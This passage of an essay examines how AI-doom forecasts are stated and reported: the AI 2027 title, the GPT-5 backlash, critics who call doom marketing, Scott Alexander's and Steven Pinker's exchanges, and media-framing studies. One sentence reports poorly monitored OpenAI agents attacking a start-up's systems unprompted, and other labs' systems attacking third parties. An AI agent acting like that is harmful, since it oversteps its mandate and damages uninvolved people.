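The title also made later revisions look bigger. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His median for AGI had slipped two years, from 2028 to 2030, but anyone who took the title for his old forecast would have thought it had slipped three. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians. It admitted that the comparison was "tricky", since it hadn't reported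 the old medians very prominently.

We can't tell from these examples what share of readers got the wrong idea. Some coverage was careful from the start. In launch week, The Star called AI 2027 a "detailed fictional scenario" about what could happen. The authors can also fairly point out, as a reply quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* does, that the caveat was in the first footnote, but it was easy to miss there. In the introduction to the PDF edition, they admit that "much of this is guesswork" and give no medians. On the website, they call a passage about AI overtaking humans "over the course of 2027" "roughly our median guess". This seems to refer to the speed of the change once it begins, but a reader could easily take it to mean the date. In November 2025, more than seven months after launch, the authors added a plain statement near the top that they didn't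 know when AGI would arrive.

Lifland conceded to AXRP that the name made people focus on the date more than the authors had anticipated. He still thought it had done more good than harm, because many people came away believing that AGI could happen quickly, which was roughly what the authors wanted to convey. He put the attention it received at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. A range of dates in the title would probably have attracted less attention.

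A commenter on Ord's essay called it "a bit disingenuous" to name the scenario after the most likely year even though the authors' medians were later. One of the authors replied that this was fine as long as the year wasn't at the extremes of the forecast and they were transparent about the choice. That is a reasonable standard for people who read footnotes. But the title led everyone else to believe a forecast that the authors didn't hold, so for them the argument from honesty counts against it. The objection shows that the median belonged somewhere people would see it, not that advocates should hide their dates.

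### A year, a range or a probability

How an advocate states a forecast changes what a listener can do with it. Ord illustrates this with the forecast Kokotajlo held in early 2026 of when AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Way of stating it | Kokotajlo's forecast | What a listener could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 | He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then |
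| Median | 2030 | Arrival after 2030 was about as likely as before |
| 80% range | 2027 to after 2050 | Most of the probability was in the first few years |
| Probability by a date | 28% by the end of this presidential term, 63% by the end of the next | The remaining 37% was spread over decades |

Ord thinks a single year is the worst choice. Academics may hope that people will hear it as a median, but he says most people treat it as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A range is safer but harder to use. Kokotajlo's range ends after 2050, so it could take decades to prove wrong, which is a defect by his own standard. One of Ord's readers told friends that the date "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and felt they found this "pathetically vague".

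Forecasts that give a probability by a date are the most useful for planning, and people can score them fairly. A common method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that the AI would arrive by the end of 2028. Suppose a sceptic had given 2%. If the AI doesn't arrive by then, Kokotajlo scores 0.07 and the sceptic almost 0, which is slightly better. If it does, Kokotajlo scores 0.53 and the sceptic 0.96. On this measure, the AI not arriving by then would be a poor reason to call Kokotajlo discredited, though one result is little evidence of anyone's skill.

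It is hard to get ordinary listeners to take in the numbers. Another commenter suggested giving three, the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th, as American universities do with admission test scores. The reader with the baffled friends thought this would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. Ord himself suggested telling people that leading forecasters expect AI of this kind by 2040 but "can't rule out" an earlier arrival, even before 2030. This is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 30%, and an official deciding on an expensive security rule needs to know which. Kokotajlo could have said in early 2026 that there was about a one-in-four chance by the end of 2028 and that it would probably happen by 2033. That one sentence would have been harder to mistake for a prophecy about 2027.

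## Critics who say the forecasts failed or serve the industry

Kokotajlo expected people to call him discredited in 2028, but the first critics did so in August 2025, four months after *AI 2027* was published. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and two White House advisers declared that the predictions had failed. Other critics object to the predictions whether or not they come true. Many of them study the harm AI does now, and they think imminent superintelligence is a story the AI industry tells to make money.

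### The GPT-5 episode

People expected a lot of GPT-5 because of what GPT-4 had done, and Sam Altman raised expectations further by saying that the new model scared him and was like having a PhD adviser on any topic. In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Garrison Lovely recalls that GPT-4 was far better than the model before it, and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about existential risk soon after it came out in March 2023. Advocates gained an audience largely because AI seemed to be moving faster than almost anyone had expected. They could therefore lose that audience if a new model made progress seem slow.

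OpenAI botched the launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It withdrew all its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision. There were technical bugs, and users couldn't tell which model was answering them. *New Scientist* reported that the model's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Two weeks later, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) gathered headlines that called AI a "mass delusion event" and "a big nothing". Gary Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, though he estimated it was only about 8 to 15 years away.

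Two days after the launch, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in a long statement on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." Lichtenberg (2025) reported his four reasons in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

Sacks began by saying that doomers had wrongly assumed one leading model would rapidly improve itself into AGI and leave every rival behind. Instead, he said, the top models had similar scores and companies kept leapfrogging one another. This is a fair objection to one account of how AGI might arrive, but it hardly weakens *AI 2027*, in which a Chinese rival is only two months behind and the narrow lead makes it harder for the Americans to stop.

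Two of his other reasons were mostly about who would make money. One was that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, so no company could easily gain a monopoly. The other was that start-ups would build specialised products on top of the general models, so no single system would capture all the value. AI could still be dangerous even if both were true. Lovely points out that safety features are trivial to remove from a model that anyone can download.

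Sacks's remaining reason, that AI still needed people, bears more directly on existential risk. He wrote that models needed context, heavy prompting and someone to check their output, and that they were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. That may have been a reasonable description of the products he was using, but it was soon out of date. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) describes a swarm of poorly monitored OpenAI agents that attacked an AI start-up's systems without anyone telling them to, and reports that systems from several other labs had also attacked third parties.

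Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was blunter than Sacks, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

### What one disappointing model could prove

Lovely replied that the press was comparing GPT-5 with the wrong models. Journalists had compared GPT-4 with much older technology, but they compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old. When he asked the *New Scientist* reporter which benchmarks showed a slowdown, one of the reporter's two examples was a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%. GPT-5 scored only a few points higher, but no model could gain another 42 points from 86%. On a harder test of real-world coding, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

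The evaluator METR avoids this ceiling by estimating the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Obsolete gives nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The first increase was 33-fold and the second 27-fold, which Lovely concedes suggests a relative slowdown. But the first took 34 months and the second took 29, so progress on this measure slightly sped up, with task length doubling about every 6.7 months in the first period and about every 6.1 months in the second.

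It didn't feel that way because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names. In December 2024 it had announced a reasoning model that beat the previous best scores by double digits on some of the hardest mathematics, science and programming tests. Lovely thinks that model would have seemed more deserving of the name GPT-5. He also admits that benchmarks can mislead. In one METR experiment, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought they were working faster.

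Lovely caught the *Financial Times* cutting a quotation in a way that changed its meaning. The paper quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. The paper restored the words after Brundage complained, but didn't mention the change in a correction.

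The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 gave Krishnan a reasonable case if "imminent" meant AGI within six months or perhaps a year, but that it was almost no evidence if the word meant within several years. He compared Krishnan's claim to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a growing risk of war between the great powers had been a fever dream.

The dates support Mowshowitz. The earlier of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians was 2028, so neither forecast could have failed by August 2025. GPT-5 could at most have been evidence that they would fail. Some forecasters did push their dates back that year, but they didn't abandon their forecasts.

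Critics had a better example in the March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz judged this definitively false, put the real share at about 40%, and said people should give less weight to Anthropic's projections.

Amodei was more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing. Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told the Washington Post in September 2026 that he hadn't at first taken seriously Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineers' work. He no longer writes code, because AI does it for him. According to Reporter.gr's *AI*, a Greek report on the interview, Lambert credited the safety movement with remarkable foresight about technology, but added that this doesn't make its more speculative predictions true. A good record of forecasting what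 AI can do is a reason to trust the same people's next forecast of its abilities, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate that it will kill everyone.

AI hasn't hit the wall that the press wrote about in 2025. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Alexander pointed out to one sceptic. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) describes the new calls for regulation that followed his announcement. Zvi reviewed the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI #195* on November 19, and thought superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

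Critics who treated one disappointing model as proof against the advocates should count these results in the advocates' favour. By September 2026, Sacks had left his White House post and was making a different accusation. He said that labs were free to slow down without anyone's approval, and that when they asked the government to intervene, they were asking it to protect them from competition.

### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

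Even before ChatGPT, critics, including some in the AI safety community, suspected that predictions of imminent AGI served somebody's interests. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people had incentives to exaggerate how close AGI was, because predicting a near date attracts money and attention.

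The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, extended a similar suspicion to the whole industry in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). It argued that companies constantly say AGI is close because the promise keeps money flowing into data centres. The promise also protects the dominance of the handful of companies that control the computing power needed to build ever-larger models. If one company doesn't reach AGI, another supposedly will, which makes the whole project look inevitable.

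AI Now also thinks the promise of AGI lets people dismiss other problems. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate. He said people weren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, and AI Now paraphrases the rest of his reasoning as a bet that AGI has the best chance of solving it. A company promising AGI can say the future system will figure out the solution, whereas older promises of a technical fix had to explain how the technology would work.

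In this account, AI safety advocates help sell AI. AI Now calls the promise of AGI and the fear of existential risk "twin myths" because both depict flawed systems as enormously powerful. Warning that AI could kill everyone also encourages governments to race China to build it. AI Now even says that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. It cites only one 2023 article about Hinton's fears, which can't show how much money or policy resulted from them. Marcus made the same charge, also without measuring the effect.

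Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-writes the Mystery AI Hype Theater newsletter, has pressed this view for years. In an August 2023 Scientific American opinion article, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged policymakers to rely on research into harms such as the disempowerment of the poor and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Amid the alarm of September 2026, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) complained in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that policymakers were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". They quoted their own book, which called doomers and boosters, the people who promise that AI will solve everything, "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

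Bender held to this view in November. Asked in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes. She said that both groups present AI as inevitable and imminent, and that the media leave people to decide only whether the all-powerful machines will be good or bad. When Anthropic's shares began trading later that month, KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reported the harms she thought regulators should look at, including damage to the environment, labour, education and healthcare.

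Bender is right about some of the people she describes. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in November that "superintelligence is arriving", and his company sells AI, though he also said the industry should stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. But she also attributes a belief in imminence and inevitability to advocates who reject one or both. Holly Elmore campaigns for a pause because she thinks people can stop the companies. Neither Stuart Russell nor David Krueger rests his argument on a near date, though Bender assumes that everyone who warns that AI could kill us all does so.

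Predicting that AGI will arrive soon also damages an advocate's credibility more with critics like Bender. Sacks and Krishnan thought such predictions discredited advocates once the technology seemed to be behind schedule, but Bender regards them as advertising as soon as they are made. Waiting to see whether they come true would therefore not win her over.

Part of the critique has become harder to believe now that AI has begun solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI Now endorsed several scholars' view that AI can't create anything and can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. But the argument about money and power doesn't depend on this claim. If AI is as capable as the companies hoped, it matters even more that a few of them control it.

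### Who counts as an expert

In October 2026, Philip Ball applied the critique to the uproar that began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, he found it odd that a junior researcher could set off a political scramble with claims that others had made for years. He was dismayed that journalists rarely asked where the claims came from and seemed to assume that the people who build the technology must know best.

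Ball describes an exchange on the BBC's Newsnight about an estimate by another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that this was "not unreasonable", and she gave a stunned reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has trained people to respond this way by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and argues that critics should challenge the framing of the debate rather than the probabilities.

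The people this shuts out, according to AI Now, include nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI on patients and parents who have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Talk of AGI makes technical experts the default authorities on these decisions, even where they have no experience of nursing or schools.

This argument is persuasive about nursing but much less so about extinction. A nurse knows things about patient care that an AI researcher doesn't, but neither nurses nor linguists have special insight into whether people could control a superintelligence. AI researchers don't have much either, since nobody has built one, so Derbyshire could have asked Hinton how he knew. If journalists followed Ball's advice to dispute the framing instead of the numbers, they wouldn't find out whether 10% was a good estimate.

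Some people who want tougher rules on AI companies do not share this suspicion. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

### Scott Alexander's reply

People often conflate several versions of the accusation against the companies. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took Hubinger's warning for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, although a blunder hurts the company and marketing is meant to help it. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduced an interview with the computer scientist by asking whether the apocalyptic storyline was a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

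In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander distinguished three accusations: that companies talk about danger to make their products sound impressive, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only big companies can meet. He called all three "clearly false" and offered evidence about who holds these fears and since when.

His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and about 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. It would be strange for so many people with nothing to sell to share this fear if it were only marketing.

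Advocates sometimes overstate this result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the surveyed researchers' median estimate was roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the survey doesn't give the chance of extinction alone.

To challenge the companies' promises, AI Now cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with the survey Alexander uses to show that the fear is genuine. If both samples had come from the same population, at least a quarter of it must have doubted that scaling would produce AGI and still seen a 10% or greater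 chance of catastrophe. The samples were different and both predate the breakthroughs of 2026, so that fraction is only an illustration. But it suggests that many researchers have worried about AI without believing the industry's claims about how soon AGI would come.

Alexander also cites evidence that company leaders feared AI before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of superintelligence risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried on the 80,000 Hours podcast about getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman,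 the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

This rules out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. A sales motive also doesn't easily explain the warnings of many people who have left AI companies. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. However, Alexander's division between insiders and outsiders is less clear than he makes it sound. He lists Paul Christiano among those who left, but Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Hinton spent years at Google before he quit.

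The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their current employees from discussing existential risk. He thinks a company that wanted to spread the fear wouldn't do this. But companies also like to control who delivers their marketing messages, so this is weaker evidence than the resignations.

Even if the warnings are sincere, that doesn't answer all of the critics' objections. Ball already accepts that the industry's leaders seem to believe their own myth. AI Now objects mostly to the story's effects, and a sincere warning can attract investors or crowd out news about healthcare just as well as a cynical one. Alexander's survey doesn't address those effects, and neither AI Now nor Ball shows how much attention or money the warnings shifted. Bender could also object that a poll of AI researchers relies on the people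 whose authority she disputes.

The argument about rules is harder to settle, because an honest company and a greedy one might ask for the same thing. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei wants a waiver from competition law so that labs could agree to slow down without illegally colluding. This partly answers Sacks, since a lab that slows down alone may lose to the others, but a cartel would want the same waiver. Officials can judge the proposal by its terms, such as whether smaller companies could afford to comply, without deciding what Amodei believes.

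The critics have commercial interests too. Aiden Gomez, who objects to a few dominant companies setting safety standards for the world, founded Cohere, one of their smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers centralised control of AI a bigger danger than a takeover by AI. According to Alexander, he runs a $3 billion AI company. The argument for discounting Amodei's warning because he sells AI therefore also applies to LeCun's reassurance.

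### Steven Pinker on safety and doom

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wants to keep AI safety and drop the predictions of doom. In September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and explained why he doubts that AI will destroy humanity.

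IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, gives Pinker's main objection, which is that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. One famous example, an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, assumes that a brilliant system would pursue a single goal to a crazy extreme. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and human control would help with these, and that doomsday stories wouldn't. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

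Alexander answered with his own letter, in which he called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. Much of the letter concerns whether intelligence is one thing that AI can keep getting more of. Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that abilities tend to rise together, citing research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also brought up a joke paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions too, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

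Alexander then held Pinker to his past forecasts. Language models in 2022 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table when somebody adds one to two. In an argument that year, Alexander expected larger models to get this right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023, Pinker also doubted that AI would improve exponentially. This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions about how capable AI will become, as he has more or less conceded. It doesn't refute his claim that a very capable AI might have no wish to dominate anyone. Nor does the advocates' success in predicting AI that writes code prove that AI will kill us.

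Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay whose subtitle refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". It opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which the AI releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. Pinker gives Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, from one in five to one in three, and says that Alexander hasn't attached dates to them. He notes that 2027 was about six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had treated it as the most likely year.

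Unlike many journalists, Pinker mentions that the forecasters' median dates for AGI were later than 2027. But 2027 was the year they considered most likely, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. A reader who learned of *AI 2027* from his essay could easily think that *AI 2027* predicted the end of the world in 2027.

Pinker's distinction also doesn't help advocates like Russell, who want to separate the danger of extinction from the date. Pinker would have people work on AI safety without taking that danger very seriously, so Russell would still count as a doomer under his distinction.

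## How news coverage ties advocates to near dates

David Krueger's listeners may well have gotten the idea that he is warning about the next few years from news coverage. Few people read timeline models, but many more read articles in which a reporter has chosen a handful of people and a sentence or two from each. Communication scholars call this framing, because what reporters select and emphasize suggests to readers what an issue is about. Robert Entman gave the best-known account of it in 1993. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, caution that audiences rarely adopt a frame unchanged, because their education, values and experience of a topic also affect what they take from a story. To blame the news for what people assume about advocates, we'd need evidence that coverage links advocates to near dates and that readers learn the link from it.

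A reporter can link advocates to near dates without misquoting anyone. According to *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, British news outlets shape expectations of AI partly through their choice of sources, and quoting two sources in one article can suggest something that neither said. A story in Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman saying that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Dario Amodei saying that it could come as early as 2026. According to the same story, the belief that current methods will produce AGI leads people to imagine futures ranging from abundance to human extinction. A reader skimming it could conclude that people who fear extinction expect AGI by 2026, though both forecasts came from the heads of AI companies.

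Company leaders have supplied the press with dates for years. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists several, including Altman's September 2024 estimate of a "few thousand days" to superintelligence and a June 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so readers can reasonably count them among the people warning about AI.

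Editing can also reduce a warning to its forecast. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used 57 interviews with AI professionals and a large collection of newspaper articles and social media posts to study how people make sense of AI. They suggest that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" may shrink to "Superintelligence is coming" as it spreads. They didn't measure how often this happens. If it happens often, the forecast spreads without the conditional argument that Stuart Russell or Nate Soares would make.

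### How a few people come to stand for the group

Readers tend to generalise from a vivid example. In *Insensitivity to sample bias* (1980), the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a man presented as a prison guard, who seemed either humane or brutal. People who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than people who saw the brutal one, even when the experimenters had told them that the guard was very unusual. Newspaper readers usually get no such warning about an advocate.

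To see how far this could mislead someone, suppose that four of 20 advocates give near dates. Over a month, newspapers print 20 quotations from advocates, 14 of them from those four. A reader who treats the quotations as a fair sample will infer that 70% of advocates give near dates, when the true figure is 20%. Every quotation could be accurate, because the error comes entirely from how often reporters quote each person. On average, they quote each of the four more than nine times as often as each of the others (3.5 times versus 0.375).

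A reader who kept track of names would still overestimate the share of advocates who give near dates, though by less. If six different people supplied the other six quotations, the reader has seen ten advocates quoted, four of whom gave near dates. That suggests 40%, twice the true share, because the reader never hears of the ten advocates whom nobody quoted.

Reporters return to the same people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier research on 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. That research covered AI experts in general and doesn't show whether the most cited scholars gave nearer dates than the others.

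People can also see a link between two things merely because both are uncommon, an error psychologists call illusory correlation. David Hamilton and Robert Gifford demonstrated it in *Illusory correlation in interpersonal perception* (1976), using 39 short descriptions of things people had done, 26 about group A and 13 about group B. About 31% of each group's behaviours were undesirable, eight for group A and four for group B. Participants nevertheless attributed roughly half of the undesirable behaviours to group B, when the right answer was a third. Hamilton and Gifford's explanation was that unusual behaviour by a member of the smaller group is distinctive, and so easier to remember. When they made desirable behaviours the rare ones in a second experiment, participants attributed too many of those to group B.

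An advocate predicting AGI by a particular year would once have been a distinctive pairing of this kind. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles from 2021 and 2022 that Vicsek and her colleagues examined, and the articles hardly mentioned AGI. By late 2026, neither advocates nor near dates were rare in the news, so the effect has probably weakened. Hamilton and Gifford designed their study so that the groups did not really differ, whereas advocates probably are more likely than most people to expect AGI soon. If so, readers are exaggerating a real link.

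### One label for people who disagree

Labels make people exaggerate differences between groups. In *Classification and quantitative judgement* (1963), Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines. When the four shorter lines carried the letter A and the four longer ones the letter B, people overestimated the gap between the two sets. Tajfel and Wilkes found only weak signs that labels also made the lines within a set look more alike, the effect that would matter for advocates.

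In a 1980 experiment by George Quattrone and Edward Jones, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched one student make a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, and then guessed how many students at that person's university would choose the same. They generalised more from the one student when he attended the other university. Most newspaper readers are outsiders to AI safety, so they may likewise take one advocate's date as typical.

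"Doomer" is the label that most obviously invites readers to associate advocates with near dates. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* used it in the headline for a group that included both Krueger, who gives a near date, and Russell, who doesn't rely on one. Gary Marcus wrote of "AGI-is-nigh doomers", which suggests that even a critic didn't think the word alone conveyed its targets' beliefs about dates. When David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong after GPT-5, he was attacking a prediction of rapid self-improvement, but readers could blame that prediction on anyone else they call a doomer. Some headlines put the word in quotation marks to signal distance from it, as Lichtenberg's on Sacks did, while others, such as Platformer's on the Trump administration's "AI doomer moment", use it without them.

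A handful of headlines can't show how common the label is or how readers understand it. "Doom" also suggests certain disaster more than a particular year. But a headline writer who needs one short word for everyone worried about extinction can't distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2028 from someone who would be just as worried about it arriving in 2060.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, uses "doomers" as a criticism in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She writes that, by "the doomers' logic", everything is on the table, from liability for AI developers to talk of violence against AI labs. This attributes the most extreme proposals to a group that includes many people who reject them. She names Scott Alexander as one of the group's leading figures, though he gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters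 to explain who is issuing a warning, what ideas influenced them and who funds their work. That would help readers judge possible motives, but unless reporters also asked each person when they expect AGI, it would probably strengthen the impression that people in the same network believe the same things.

The word "AI" causes a related confusion because journalists commonly use it for both AGI and generative AI, the kind that produces text and images today, as Nieman Lab's *"AI" discourse as misinformation* points out. A warning about AGI in an article about ChatGPT can sound like a claim that ChatGPT is about to become AGI. Krueger's listeners also assume he is making that claim.

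### Cautious before ChatGPT, alarmed afterwards

Vicsek and her colleagues examined AI coverage in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained students coded the 208 articles in which AI was a central topic. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, and 90% focused on the present. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent, and usually appeared when someone was criticising them as hype. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Readers could hardly have learned from this coverage that advocates expected AGI soon.

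Ryazanov and colleagues found much more alarm in the months after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after November 30, 2022. Software labelled the situations, which linguists call frames, that words in each sentence evoke. The word "warn", for example, evokes a Warning, which has a speaker and a topic. These frames are much narrower than Entman's. Warnings tripled as a share of all labelled frames. The proportion of articles with any language of danger rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

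The increase in the number of articles probably mattered more to readers than that seven-point rise. The sites published 132 articles about AI a month before ChatGPT and 842 after it. Multiplying these by the two percentages gives about 50 articles a month with language of danger before ChatGPT and about 380 after. The articles came from Google, which may favour recent ones, so the real increase could be smaller.

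Two people read 400 of the sentences that contained such language, half from each period, to find out what the danger was. AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones by one reader's count, and in 31% and 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from ordinary misuse such as fraud, which is unrelated to AGI. But very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. Readers who aren't told which "dangers of AI" are meant have to guess what they are and when they might arrive.

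Spanish newspapers mentioned AI's threat to humanity more often than any other risk from AI. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,705 texts about AI from six Spanish newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched for the word "risk" and found 547 statements that identified who or what AI might harm. Of these, 27.7% named civilisation and humanity, and 26.5% named individuals. The humanity category is broader than extinction, since it includes autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage.

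Almost two-thirds of the 152 statements about civilisation and humanity came in April, May and November 2023. García-Orosa and colleagues connect these peaks with that year's open letters and the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November. The statement on extinction came out on May 30, so it can't easily explain all of May's rise. Neither that statement nor the letter calling for a pause predicted when AGI would arrive, so newspapers evidently didn't need a predicted date to write about threats to humanity.

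### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found existential risk much less prominent than the Spanish study did. The researchers used a language model to sort English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk from AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risk and 50.6% mentioned risks to society such as lost jobs or political deception.

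Most of the difference disappears once we ask what each group of researchers was counting.

| Study | Period | What the share is out of | Share on existential or similar risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 articles about AI | "A few" articles |
| García-Orosa and colleagues | December 2022 to November 2023 | 547 statements using the word "risk" | 27.7% |
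| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | 16,312 articles reporting harm or risk | 7.24% |

The 152 Spanish statements came from 2,705 texts, so at most 5.6% of the texts contained one. In the 27-country study, the 7.24% amounts to about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles about AI, or 2.8%. A search for the word "risk" will miss some warnings, and the two categories don't match exactly. Still, both figures suggest that a large majority of articles about AI didn't discuss the end of humanity.

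Timing and the choice of outlet each explain much of the remaining contrast. The year of coverage Vicsek studied ended before ChatGPT appeared. Vicsek used three newspapers with paywalls, while Ryazanov deliberately left such papers out in favour of free sites like the Daily Mail and Fox News. Newspapers of the same type also differ, with benefits dominating in 58% of The Wall Street Journal's articles and only 29% of The Washington Post's.

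Older research mostly found favourable coverage too. In Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, 

for instance, there is a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI. Nearly 60% of the British articles in one 2018 study concerned the industry's own products, initiatives or announcements.

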